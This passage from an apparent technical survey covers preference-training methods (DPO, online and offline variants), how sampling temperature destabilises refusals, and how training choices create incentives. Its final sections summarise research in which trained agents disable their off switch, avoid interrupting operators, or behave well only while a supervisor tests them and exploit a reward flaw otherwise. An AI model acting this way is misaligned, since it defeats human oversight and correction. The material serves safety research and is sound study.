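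The argument depends on using the same engine for rollouts and for serving users. If a company later compresses the model further or moves it to other hardware, the deployed policy is a third policy that was not checked during training. Similarly, computing the KL penalty in the training engine controls the drift of π, so a developer who wants to limit the drift of the deployed model has to measure μ as well.

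### Refusals under other decoding settings

Users and companies also choose their own sampling settings, which can change a model's behavior far more than rounding does. In the two-response example from the first section, the optimum gives the better response a probability of 0.731. At temperature 0.5 this becomes 0.881, as if the designer had doubled the reward. Higher temperatures make rare choices more common. If a model choosing between two options complies with a dangerous request one time in 10,000 at temperature 1, it complies about one time in 100 at temperature 2.

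*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025; revised October 2026) measured how refusals vary in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For 18 to 28 percent of the prompts, depending on the model, the label changed at least once across the 20 responses. The table shows how often the label changed between seeds at a fixed temperature.

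| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

Some of the changes at temperature 0 come from the inference engine. Greedy decoding should give the same text every time, but Qwen2.5 produced identical responses across all five seeds for only 17.6 percent of the prompts, compared with 73.4 percent for Llama. Other changes come from the labeling, because Claude sometimes labeled identical responses differently, as it did for 9 of the 154 prompts on which Qwen2.5's five greedy responses matched. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the share of prompts with any change in label across the 20 responses fell from an average of 24.9 percent to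 11.4 percent.

Compliance did not rise overall as refusals became less stable. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0 percent, which Larsen suggests may reflect less coherent answers. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of refusals, also found that the overall results of six models hardly differed between greedy decoding and temperature 0.7, though an average can stay the same while outcomes for individual prompts change in both directions.

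*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models at temperature 2.0, drawing ten samples for each prompt that a model had refused under greedy decoding. On average, 91.9 percent of the samples were still coherent refusals, ranging from 84.0 to 97.9 percent across models. But for 14.5 to 38.2 percent of the refused prompts, at least one of the ten samples was a coherent response that did not refuse.

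## Offline and online preference optimization with DPO

PPO and GRPO need fresh rollouts throughout training, which take compute and introduce the mismatches described in the previous section. DPO avoids rollouts by training on a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) derived the method from the KL-regularized objective and presented it as a simpler way to reach the same optimum. The derivation is valid under certain assumptions about the raters, the model and the data. When one of these assumptions fails, the loss can keep falling while the policy moves away from the optimum. In one experiment, two models trained only to refuse harmful requests began to comply with more of them.

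### From preferences to a loss

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, describes how people choose between two options. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r and that raters prefer y_w (the "winner") to y_l (the "loser") with probability

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73.1 percent chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95.3 percent chance. DPO combines the two usual stages of fitting a reward model to choices between responses and then maximizing its reward.

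1. Assume that the raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model for some reward r. This rules out circular preferences, in which A usually beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.
2. Take the KL-regularized optimum from the first section, q(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x). This step assumes that the model can express any distribution, including q.
3. Solve this equation for the reward: r(x, y) = β log(q(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The solution exists only for responses that the reference can produce.
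4. Substitute the result into the Bradley–Terry model. Both rewards contain the same term β log Z(x), which cancels. This makes the method practical, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response.
5. Replace the unknown q with the trainable policy π, and choose π to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. This recovers q only if the data cover the responses that matter and contain enough comparisons to show how often each one wins.

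The resulting loss is the average over the data of

−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/ρ(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/ρ(y_l|x)))

Rafailov and colleagues call β log(π/ρ) the implicit reward. In the two-response example from the first section, with rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 1, raters choose the better response 73.1 percent of the time. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by 1. The better response then has a probability of 0.731, which is the correct optimum.

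Real data sets usually contain a single label for each pair. If all the recorded choices for a pair favor the same response, the loss for that pair has no minimum and keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards grows. In the example, the better response's probability would approach 1 at any β, and β would only determine how fast the gradient fades as the gap grows. With β = 0.1, the two log-ratios must differ by 10 nats before the weight on a pair drops from 0.5 to 0.27. In practice, the learning rate, the number of training steps and the parameters shared by all pairs stop the drift, but none of these appears in the stated objective.

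### How both responses can become less likely

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred and rejected responses probabilities of 0.4 each and all other responses a combined 0.2. With β = 1, the two policies below have the same loss.

| | Preferred | Rejected | All others | DPO loss | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
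| Reference | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Policy A | 0.727 | 0.073 | 0.200 | 0.095 | 0.31 |
| Policy B | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.890 | 0.095 | 1.15 |

Under Policy B, the preferred response's probability has fallen by three-quarters. The loss doesn't measure this drop, and it doesn't depend on whether the other responses are good or bad.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the log-probability of preferred responses while training lowers the loss. The displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Razin and colleagues produced the effect by training on one prompt at a time with one-token answers, although earlier work had attributed it to limited model capacity or interactions among many examples. Each prompt asked the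 model whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability.

They trace this to the way a model picks a token. The model computes an internal vector for the current position, and each token's logit is the dot product of that vector with a fixed vector for the token. DPO moves the internal vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, so whatever the two tokens have in common cancels. Suppose the first coordinate stands for agreement and the second for emphasis, with "Yes" at (1, 0), "No" at (−1, 0) and "Never" at (−1.5, 1). Preferring "No" to "Never" moves the internal vector by (0.5, −1). The logit of "Never" falls by 1.75 and that of "No" by 0.5, so the margin between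 them widens as intended, but the logit of "Yes" rises by 0.5.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Importance of Online Data* that falling likelihoods are desirable when the data contain only mediocre responses. In their example, three equally likely responses have feature vectors (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). If the data contain only a preference for the second over the first, an update along the difference between their vectors changes the probabilities to about 0.19, 0.31 and 0.51. Both responses in the data become less likely, while the third becomes more likely even though no rater saw it. If the reward follows the same direction as the features, the third response is the best one and DPO has extrapolated correctly. With "Yes", "No" and "Never", the same arithmetic extrapolates to the opposite of what the rater wanted.

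### Training to refuse and getting fewer refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested safety training on Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt from the refusal benchmark SORRY-Bench. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. If both responses had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one. The researchers trained each model with DPO on 85 percent of the prompts and did not try to preserve helpfulness.

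The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on the held-out prompts. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's scores don't explain the drop.

For more than 70 percent of the prompts, both responses were refusals, which makes the pair resemble "No" and "Never". To measure this similarity in longer texts, the researchers add up the model's internal vectors over all positions of a response. If H_w and H_l are the sums for the preferred and rejected responses, their score is

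CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w

CHES stands for centered hidden embedding similarity. A high score for a preference pair means that lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers the probability of the preferred one, which is called displacement. When models were trained on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, the groups with higher scores showed more displacement in every model tested. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

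One remedy is to filter the data. Training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the loss of refusals. Keeping up to 15 percent worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. Adding a supervised term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response also prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusal rates more.

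Discarding at least 85 percent of a data set is a large loss, and a simpler rule that kept only pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal would remove many of the same pairs. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher scores, and training on either of these types alone also lowered refusal rates. The models were small and trained only on unsafe prompts, so the drop could be smaller in a broad mixture of data. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO's success in general instruction-following suggests that displacement is often benign. Still, a developer who tracked only the loss would have concluded that both runs succeeded. Plotting the log-probability of the preferred responses takes almost no effort and would have shown the displacement.

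### Fixed pairs and fresh pairs

The pairs in the refusal experiment came from the models themselves, but the researchers generated them only once. As training changes the policy, such pairs increasingly contain responses that it no longer gives. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the alternatives by s, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. In offline training, s is infinite because that model is never refreshed. In online training, s is 1, and semi-online training uses values in between, such as 10 or 100. A reward model or an answer checker usually labels the new pairs.

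Pairs sampled from the current model should counteract catastrophic displacement. If harmful replies gain probability, the model begins to produce them, and the judge ranks them below refusals. An offline data set without such replies has no pairs that would lower their probability.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, measured how much fresh pairs matter. They trained both offline and online policies with IPO, the loss with a fixed target for the difference between the two log-ratios. An 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for the human raters and relabeled four public data sets on summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. The offline policy, with 770 million parameters, trained directly on these labels. For the online policy, a second preference model of the same size learned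 from the same labels and then ranked fresh pairs. Both policies therefore had the same information about the raters.

At a given KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally won more comparisons against a fixed opponent than the offline policies did. Their best win rates were higher on all four data sets, although the advantage was smaller on harmlessness and chat. The researchers tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs, so tuning is unlikely to explain the gap. They then tested five other explanations.

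| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more responses | Save the online pairs, shuffle them and train offline on them | Little improvement, except on chat |
| The offline responses are of poor quality | Train offline on pairs written by the final online policy | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| Offline policies are worse at telling good responses from bad | Use each policy to classify the original pairs | Offline policies classified better |
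| A loss that contrasts two responses works badly offline | Imitate only the better response in each pair | The gap remained, except on chat |
| The models are too small | Use policies of up to 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

The most informative test shuffles the pairs saved from the online run. Offline training on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from numerical noise, so the order alone accounts for the drop in performance after shuffling. Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that pairs can be slightly out of date. Coverage mattered more for the loss that only imitates the better response, since with that loss, training on shuffled pairs did about as well as online training.

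Offline policies identified the preferred response in 60 to 70 percent of the original pairs, while online policies scored below 50 percent but wrote better responses. Choosing between them by accuracy on preference pairs would therefore have selected a model that wrote worse responses. A policy can classify a pair correctly by making the preferred response unlikely and the rejected response even less likely. The log-probability of the preferred responses fell in every run, and most in offline training. Among the offline runs, classification accuracy had little relation to win rate.

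Offline training gave better results on pairs with at least one response from the starting model than on pairs from two later stages of online training, probably because the former reflected the policy as it was when training began. The experiments used older T5 models, a simulated rater, and IPO, which differs slightly from DPO, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current systems.

### What the data have to cover

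Song and colleagues explain the gap mathematically. The reference has global coverage if no policy can make any response more than C times as likely as the reference does. They prove that if the reference has global coverage and DPO's implicit reward has an average squared error of ε on responses from the reference, DPO's shortfall on the stated objective is at most proportional to C√ε. Without global coverage, the shortfall can be infinite.

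If we add a third response that the reference never gives to the two-response example, the correct optimum has probabilities 0.731, 0.269 and 0. A policy with probabilities 0.661, 0.243 and 0.095 keeps the same ratio between the first two responses, so it has the same DPO loss on every pair in the data, but its reverse KL divergence from the reference is infinite. A real language model gives every response at least a tiny probability, which makes C finite but often very large. If the reference gave the third response a probability of one in a million, C could reach a million and the bound would be useless. The second policy's divergence would be about 1.1 nats, ten times that of the correct optimum.

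Online reinforcement learning requires much less coverage. It generates the third response itself, so the KL penalty applies to that response, provided that the program computes the penalty's gradient correctly. If the learned reward always lies between −R and R, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward has a KL divergence of at most 2R/β from the reference, so the data have to cover only policies within that limit. This guarantee is also loose. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats, and Song and colleagues point out that even a small divergence allows a very large change in the probability of a single response.

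Their remedy, HyPO, adds a reverse KL penalty to the DPO loss and estimates it from fresh samples. The samples need no labels, so HyPO still avoids a reward model. The published algorithm uses the correct gradient for this penalty. The paper compares HyPO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
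| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

Both columns improved, which shows that DPO's extra drift had no benefit here. Song and colleagues acknowledge that PPO still achieves higher win rates on this task.

### When the model cannot express the optimum

The second step of the derivation assumes that the policy can take any form. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, examine what happens without that assumption. They treat each reward function as a point in a space with one dimension for each combination of prompt and response. Each setting of the model's parameters gives one implicit reward, and these rewards form a surface in that space. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so the surface fills only a small part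 of the space and the true reward usually lies off it. DPO picks the point on the surface that best fits the recorded comparisons, and that point depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

Their smallest example has a policy with a single parameter θ and three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The responses have probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so they are equally likely at the reference, θ = 0. Raising the probability of the first response always lowers that of the second. The table shows the results for β = 1 and unlimited data.

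| Method | First (reward 2) | Second (reward 3) | Third (reward 1) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00 |
| DPO, comparing only the first and third | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 1.85 |
| DPO, comparing only the first and second | 0.186 | 0.507 | 0.307 | 2.20 |
| Maximizing the stated objective directly | 0.091 | 0.664 | 0.245 | 2.42 |

When the data compare the first and third responses, DPO correctly learns that the first is better. However, this model can represent that preference only by making the best response less likely, which lowers the expected reward below its starting value. This happens even with correct labels, enough data and successful optimization. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model could not do worse than the reference here, because it evaluates the responses the policy actually produces.

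The reference in this example makes all three responses equally likely, so it has global coverage with C = 3. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage isn't enough for DPO to find the optimum. This is consistent with Song and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the implicit reward is already accurate on typical responses. A model that can't express the true reward doesn't meet that assumption.

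The proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the data set. A penalty restricts these numbers to changes that would not affect a small reinforcement learning step. The numbers can then account for the part of the reward that the model can't express, so the parameters can move toward the true optimum. The proof applies when β is large and the policy stays near the reference.

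On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects, Llama-3.1-8B answered 25.4 percent of questions correctly before preference training. After training on a general preference data set, it scored 27.1 percent with DPO and 39.3 percent with AuxDPO. The language-model experiments compare AuxDPO only with other offline methods, so they don't show how closely it approaches reinforcement learning. It is also unknown how far a model with billions of parameters falls short of the true reward. The toy policy is an extreme case in one respect, because it has one parameter for three responses, but a real model has to fit many prompts at once.

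### When the reference prefers the rejected response

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, start from a different weakness. Let δ be the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The KL-regularized optimum satisfies

δ(optimum) = δ(reference) + (reward gap)/β

If the reference strongly favors the rejected response, the optimum may favor it too, because the KL penalty outweighs the reward. Suppose the reference gives the preferred response a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.9. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 1, the optimum gives the preferred response a probability of only 0.232. Yang and colleagues state that DPO and reinforcement learning optimize the same objective if and only if δ(optimum) is positive for every pair in the data.

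The exact condition is doubtful, because Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that the substitution in DPO's derivation holds whatever the sign of δ. In the example, if the data show raters choosing the preferred response 73.1 percent of the time, DPO's loss also has its minimum at 0.232. The two methods diverge when every recorded choice favors the same response, because DPO then pushes δ upward without limit, but this happens for positive δ as well. The cause is therefore too few labels per pair, and the reference's preference affects how much the divergence matters.

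They also point out that DPO rewards improvement over the reference, so its loss can fall while the policy still ranks the rejected response higher. The gradient weakens as δ rises, and many pairs can stay misranked. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, the condition failed for 45.5 percent of the pairs in a common data set. Response length probably accounts for part of this figure, because δ is a difference between sums over all tokens. Its standard deviation was about 47 nats, while the reward gap divided by β averaged only 0.20. At one nat per token, a preferred response that is 50 tokens longer starts 50 nats behind because of its length alone.

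The proposed repair, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds a bonus to the stated objective for ranking preferred responses above rejected ones. In the loss, this becomes a margin that the implicit rewards must exceed:

margin = γ(1/ρ(y_w|x) + 1/ρ(y_l|x))

A large enough γ guarantees a positive δ at the optimum, but the required value depends on the true rewards, which developers don't know. Developers also can't apply the formula literally to long responses. A response with a log-probability of −200 would produce a margin of about 10⁸⁶, beyond the range of 32-bit numbers, so a working program has to scale the margin down. Because CPO changes the objective, the policy follows the labels even where the original objective would have kept the reference's choice. Yang and colleagues warn that this may amplify biases in the data.

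With an ordinary reference model, CPO did slightly better than DPO, with a length-corrected win rate of 26.6 percent against 25.1 percent on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2. The difference was much larger when the researchers first damaged the reference model by training it on rejected responses from 20 percent of the data. CPO then scored 27.6 percent and DPO 17.2 percent. DPO therefore seems to depend heavily on a good starting model, whether or not the theorem holds.

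### The case for DPO

DPO avoids many of the errors described in earlier sections because it has no rollouts, importance ratios, advantages or sampled KL estimates to implement incorrectly. It also needs no separate reward model and little tuning. Rafailov and colleagues found that it controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO and matched or exceeded PPO in summarization and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. PPO's performance depends heavily on code-level details, so such comparisons partly measure how well each method was implemented.

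A stronger argument is that the main weakness is the fixed data rather than the loss. Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO at several values of s, and also with GRPO. They used a version of GRPO that does not divide by length, made one update per batch, and labeled responses with an answer checker for mathematics and a reward model for chat. GPT-4o judged the chat benchmarks in the table.

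| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | not reported | not reported |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | not reported | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

On mathematics tasks, refreshing the model every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it after every update, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding that light shuffling did no harm. Refreshing less often also saves time, because the program can generate all the responses for an interval in parallel while training continues. On chat tasks, refreshing every 100 updates was too unstable to use, and 32 updates already covered the whole data set.

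Semi-online DPO is more complicated than the original. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw training diverge suddenly, which happened less often when they raised a small constant in the Adam optimizer. In some runs they also replaced the reference model with the current model at each refresh. On math tasks, keeping the reference fixed made it more likely that responses would become very short and performance would drop.

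Updating the reference changes the objective, however. If training converged between reference updates, each round would multiply the policy by exp(r/β), so n rounds would have the same effect as dividing β by n. In the two-response example with β = 1, the better response's probability would rise from 0.731 after one round to 0.993 after five. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves in each round, but not how far it ends up from the model that developers originally tested.

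Fresh pairs also preserve only the abilities and behavior that the reward measures. Online DPO on chat prompts alone nearly doubled the AlpacaEval score but lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4 to 35.0 percent. Training on both chat and mathematics avoided this loss, scoring 65.6 percent on AlpacaEval and 57.3 percent on Math500. Refusal behavior could weaken in the same way if the prompts or the reward model did not cover it, and these benchmarks would not detect the change.

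## Training choices that change what an agent has an incentive to do

Most of the errors described so far change how much weight a reward gets or how the program computes its gradient. Some training choices change the effective objective, meaning the behavior that training favors, without changing the reward function. For example, with the same reward, one standard learning rule trains an agent to disable its off switch, while another trains it to leave the switch alone.

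The evidence that training choices change an agent's incentives is uneven. The results on off switches are theorems about small, idealized tasks, supported by experiments in grid worlds. The results on short-sighted agents come from toy simulations. A coding error at Anthropic let the reward for production models depend on their written reasoning, but nobody has measured the effect.

### Learning from interruptions

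*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or go outside to carry boxes in. Carrying is more important, so the robot gets more reward for it. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. The designer wants the robot to keep going out whatever the weather, since the shutdowns aren't part of its task.

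In a simplified version, the robot makes one choice a day. Sorting earns a reward of 0.6. Going outside earns nothing in itself, but carrying a box afterwards earns 1 and being shut down earns 0.

Q-learning and SARSA (short for state, action, reward, state, action) both estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, they move this estimate toward a target:

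Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

SARSA: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

With γ = 1, Q-learning assigns going outside a value of 1 because it uses the value of the best next action, even if a shutdown often prevents that action. SARSA averages over what actually happens, including shutdowns, so it assigns it a value of 0.5. As a result, the Q-learning robot goes outside, while the SARSA robot stays inside to sort.

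Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, its choices approach those that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and SARSA doesn't. Their counterexample for SARSA has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. One route earns 1 per step, for a total value of 2, but passes through a state where the operator can force an action that earns nothing. A second route earns 0.9 per step, for a total of 1.8, and avoids the operator. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, the first route is worth at most 1.75, so SARSA learns to take the second.

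A small change makes SARSA safely interruptible. The modified update draws the next action from the agent's own policy instead of using the action the operator forced.

These theorems apply in the limit of infinite training, to tasks with a finite number of states where the agent can always get from any state to any other. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often. An operator who always interrupted the agent in some state would prevent this, so the probability of interruption can approach one but must not reach it too soon.

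The result also depends on what the program records. In Orseau and Armstrong's framework, an interruption replaces the agent's action, and the program learns from the replacement. If the program instead records the intended action, "carry a box", followed by a reward of 0 on rainy days, Q-learning also estimates the value of carrying at 0.5. The robot then stays inside, although neither the reward nor the learning rule has changed.

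Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, the family that includes REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO, can easily gain the same property. They also warn that discarding interrupted episodes is likely to introduce a bias, and the warehouse example shows how this happens with REINFORCE. A discarded episode contributes nothing to the update. With raw rewards, this has the same effect as giving the episode a reward of 0, so going outside is still worth only 0.5 and the robot learns to stay in. If the program first subtracts the average reward of the remaining episodes, a discarded episode counts as an average one. That average lies between 0.6 and 1, so sorting gets a negative advantage and carrying a positive one, and the robot learns to go out. Subtracting the average only reduces noise in ordinary on-policy training, but here it determines whether the robot learns to avoid the operator.

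### When something modifies the agent's actions

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to anything that changes an agent's actions. Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, made up of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. Langlois and Everitt add a function P(a | π, s), the probability that action a takes place in state s when the agent's policy is π, and call the result a modified-action Markov decision process.

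The function can depend on the whole policy, not just the current choice. It can therefore describe a supervisor who first tests the agent in a simulation, a damaged motor, or the errors from compressing a neural network. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the model's causal diagram to show that the agent observes the state, but not the modification, before it decides.

Several common definitions of the best policy are equivalent when nothing modifies the agent's actions. Langlois and Everitt prove that they are no longer equivalent once something does. The table shows which modifications affect each method's target policy. Virtual SARSA is the safely interruptible version described above, and Empirical SARSA is the standard one. Evolution strategies test whole policies and favor those that collect the most reward.

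| Method | Modifications of the current action | Modifications of later actions |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Ignored | Ignored |
| Virtual SARSA | Ignored | Ignored |
| Empirical SARSA | Ignored | Taken into account |
| Evolution strategies | Taken into account | Taken into account |

Q-learning and Virtual SARSA also provably converge to the best policy for the unmodified task, under assumptions similar to those of Orseau and Armstrong. Empirical SARSA converges only if its equations have a solution, and they may not. In one example with γ = 0.9, action 1 is worth 2 points, action 2 is worth −2, and action 3 earns 1 point and lets the agent choose again. But if the policy picks action 3 with certainty, the supervisor replaces it with action 2. While the policy still sometimes picks action 1, action 3 is worth more than 2, so it looks best. Once the policy always picks action 3, its value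 drops to −0.8 and action 1 looks best. No policy is consistent with its own value estimates, so the equations have no solution and training doesn't converge.

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways a policy can evade modifications to its actions. It can steer toward states with less supervision, for instance by disabling an off switch, or it can change how it would act under inspection so that the supervisor doesn't intervene. Evolution strategies can reinforce both kinds of evasion. Empirical SARSA can reinforce only the first, and Q-learning and Virtual SARSA reinforce neither.

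They tested this with a task that has a flaw in its reward. The agent chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality, and 10 percent of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. Completing the task properly earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, and the agent loses 3 points. For each method, all 100 training runs produced the same policy. The last column follows from these rules.

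| Method | Choice | In the simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual SARSA | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but must abort | −2.6 |
| Empirical SARSA | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but must abort | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Behavior the supervisor wants | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

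A developer who compared the methods by reward would choose evolution strategies, which found a policy that behaves well only during the supervisor's test. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual SARSA arguably preferable, although these methods earned the least reward, because their policies make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

But ignoring modifications isn't always safer, as experiments in two grid worlds from earlier work on AI safety showed. In one, the agent can press a button that disables its off switch. In the other, it can pick up a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which most of its actions become random. Q-learning and Virtual SARSA left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical SARSA and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch.

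A designer can get the right behavior in both cases by choosing which action the program records. If it records the intended action, Q-learning treats the effects of whisky as part of the task and learns to avoid them. If it records the executed action, Q-learning ignores the off switch. This works only when the modification depends on the policy's choice in the current state, so it can't handle a supervisor who tests the policy in a simulation.

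The creators of the grid worlds attributed the difference between Q-learning and SARSA to Q-learning being off-policy and SARSA being on-policy. Virtual SARSA counts against this explanation because it learns on-policy but still ignores modifications.

Language models mostly learn through policy gradients, which these theorems don't cover. The closest evidence is a small extra experiment with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method. An agent chose among three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the environment mostly executed the actions that the policy gave a low probability. Evolution strategies adapted by giving the worst action a probability of 0.65, and earned an average reward of 0.55. Q-learning and both versions of SARSA always chose the best action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices about evenly between the two better actions and earned −0.54, although choosing at random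 would have earned 0. Langlois and Everitt conclude that REINFORCE behaves differently from the other methods, but leave a precise description to future work.

It is therefore uncertain what a language model would learn if a safety filter blocked some of its actions during PPO or GRPO training. Langlois and Everitt cite a discouraging earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce adversarial examples that defeated a learned filter on its actions.

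### Short-sighted agents and outer loops

Designers can also try to limit how far into the future training takes an action's effects into account. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a system that recommends news articles and earns reward for predicting what users will click. It can earn more reward by making better predictions, or by changing its audience so that clicks become easier to predict, for instance by driving away users with unusual tastes. They call a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs "auto-induced distributional shift".

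If training counts only the reward at the current step, it gives no credit for changes to the audience that increase later rewards. Changing the audience would still improve performance, but the algorithm doesn't learn to do it. Krueger and colleagues call this a hidden incentive.

One simple test of whether the incentive stays hidden is based on the prisoner's dilemma. At each step, the agent either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both that choice and its choice at the previous step.

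| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always increases the reward at the present step by 0.5 but reduces the reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −0.5. With a discount factor of γ = 0, the later reduction shouldn't affect training, so the agent should learn to always defect. Defecting passes the test because it shows that training isn't rewarding the agent for its influence on the future.

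Agents trained with REINFORCE and γ = 0 almost always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that adjusts the training itself. It ran many agents in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changed settings such as the learning rate. It judged each agent only by its reward at the last step of the interval. The reward table and γ stayed the same, but with large populations and short intervals, the agents often cooperated.

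One explanation is that selection acts over a longer period than a single step and therefore favors agents that benefit from their own earlier cooperation. A test of this explanation used REINFORCE as the outer loop to maximize the total reward over each interval. Agents cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step, as the explanation predicts.

With population-based training, however, cooperation also appeared when the interval was one step. If one of five cooperating agents switches to defecting, it earns 0.5, the highest reward, so the program copies it over one of the cooperators. At the next step, the copy earns 0.5 because the agent it replaced had just cooperated. The original defector earns −0.5, and the program overwrites it with the copy. The defectors replace each other while the other three agents keep cooperating.

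Q-learning sometimes failed the test even without an outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs with γ = 0, the agent cooperated most of the time. An agent that cooperates now has usually cooperated at the previous step too, so cooperation tends to coincide with the higher rewards in the bottom row of the table. The program can't correct for this because it doesn't observe the previous action. The result doesn't contradict the theorems on interruption, because they assume that the program observes the full state. The failure also depended on artificial starting values. With ordinary starting values, the agent always learned to defect.

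Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another agent benefits from its cooperation. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, though it still occurred up to 20 percent of the time in populations of 10 with an interval of one step. All the Q-learning runs passed with context swapping.

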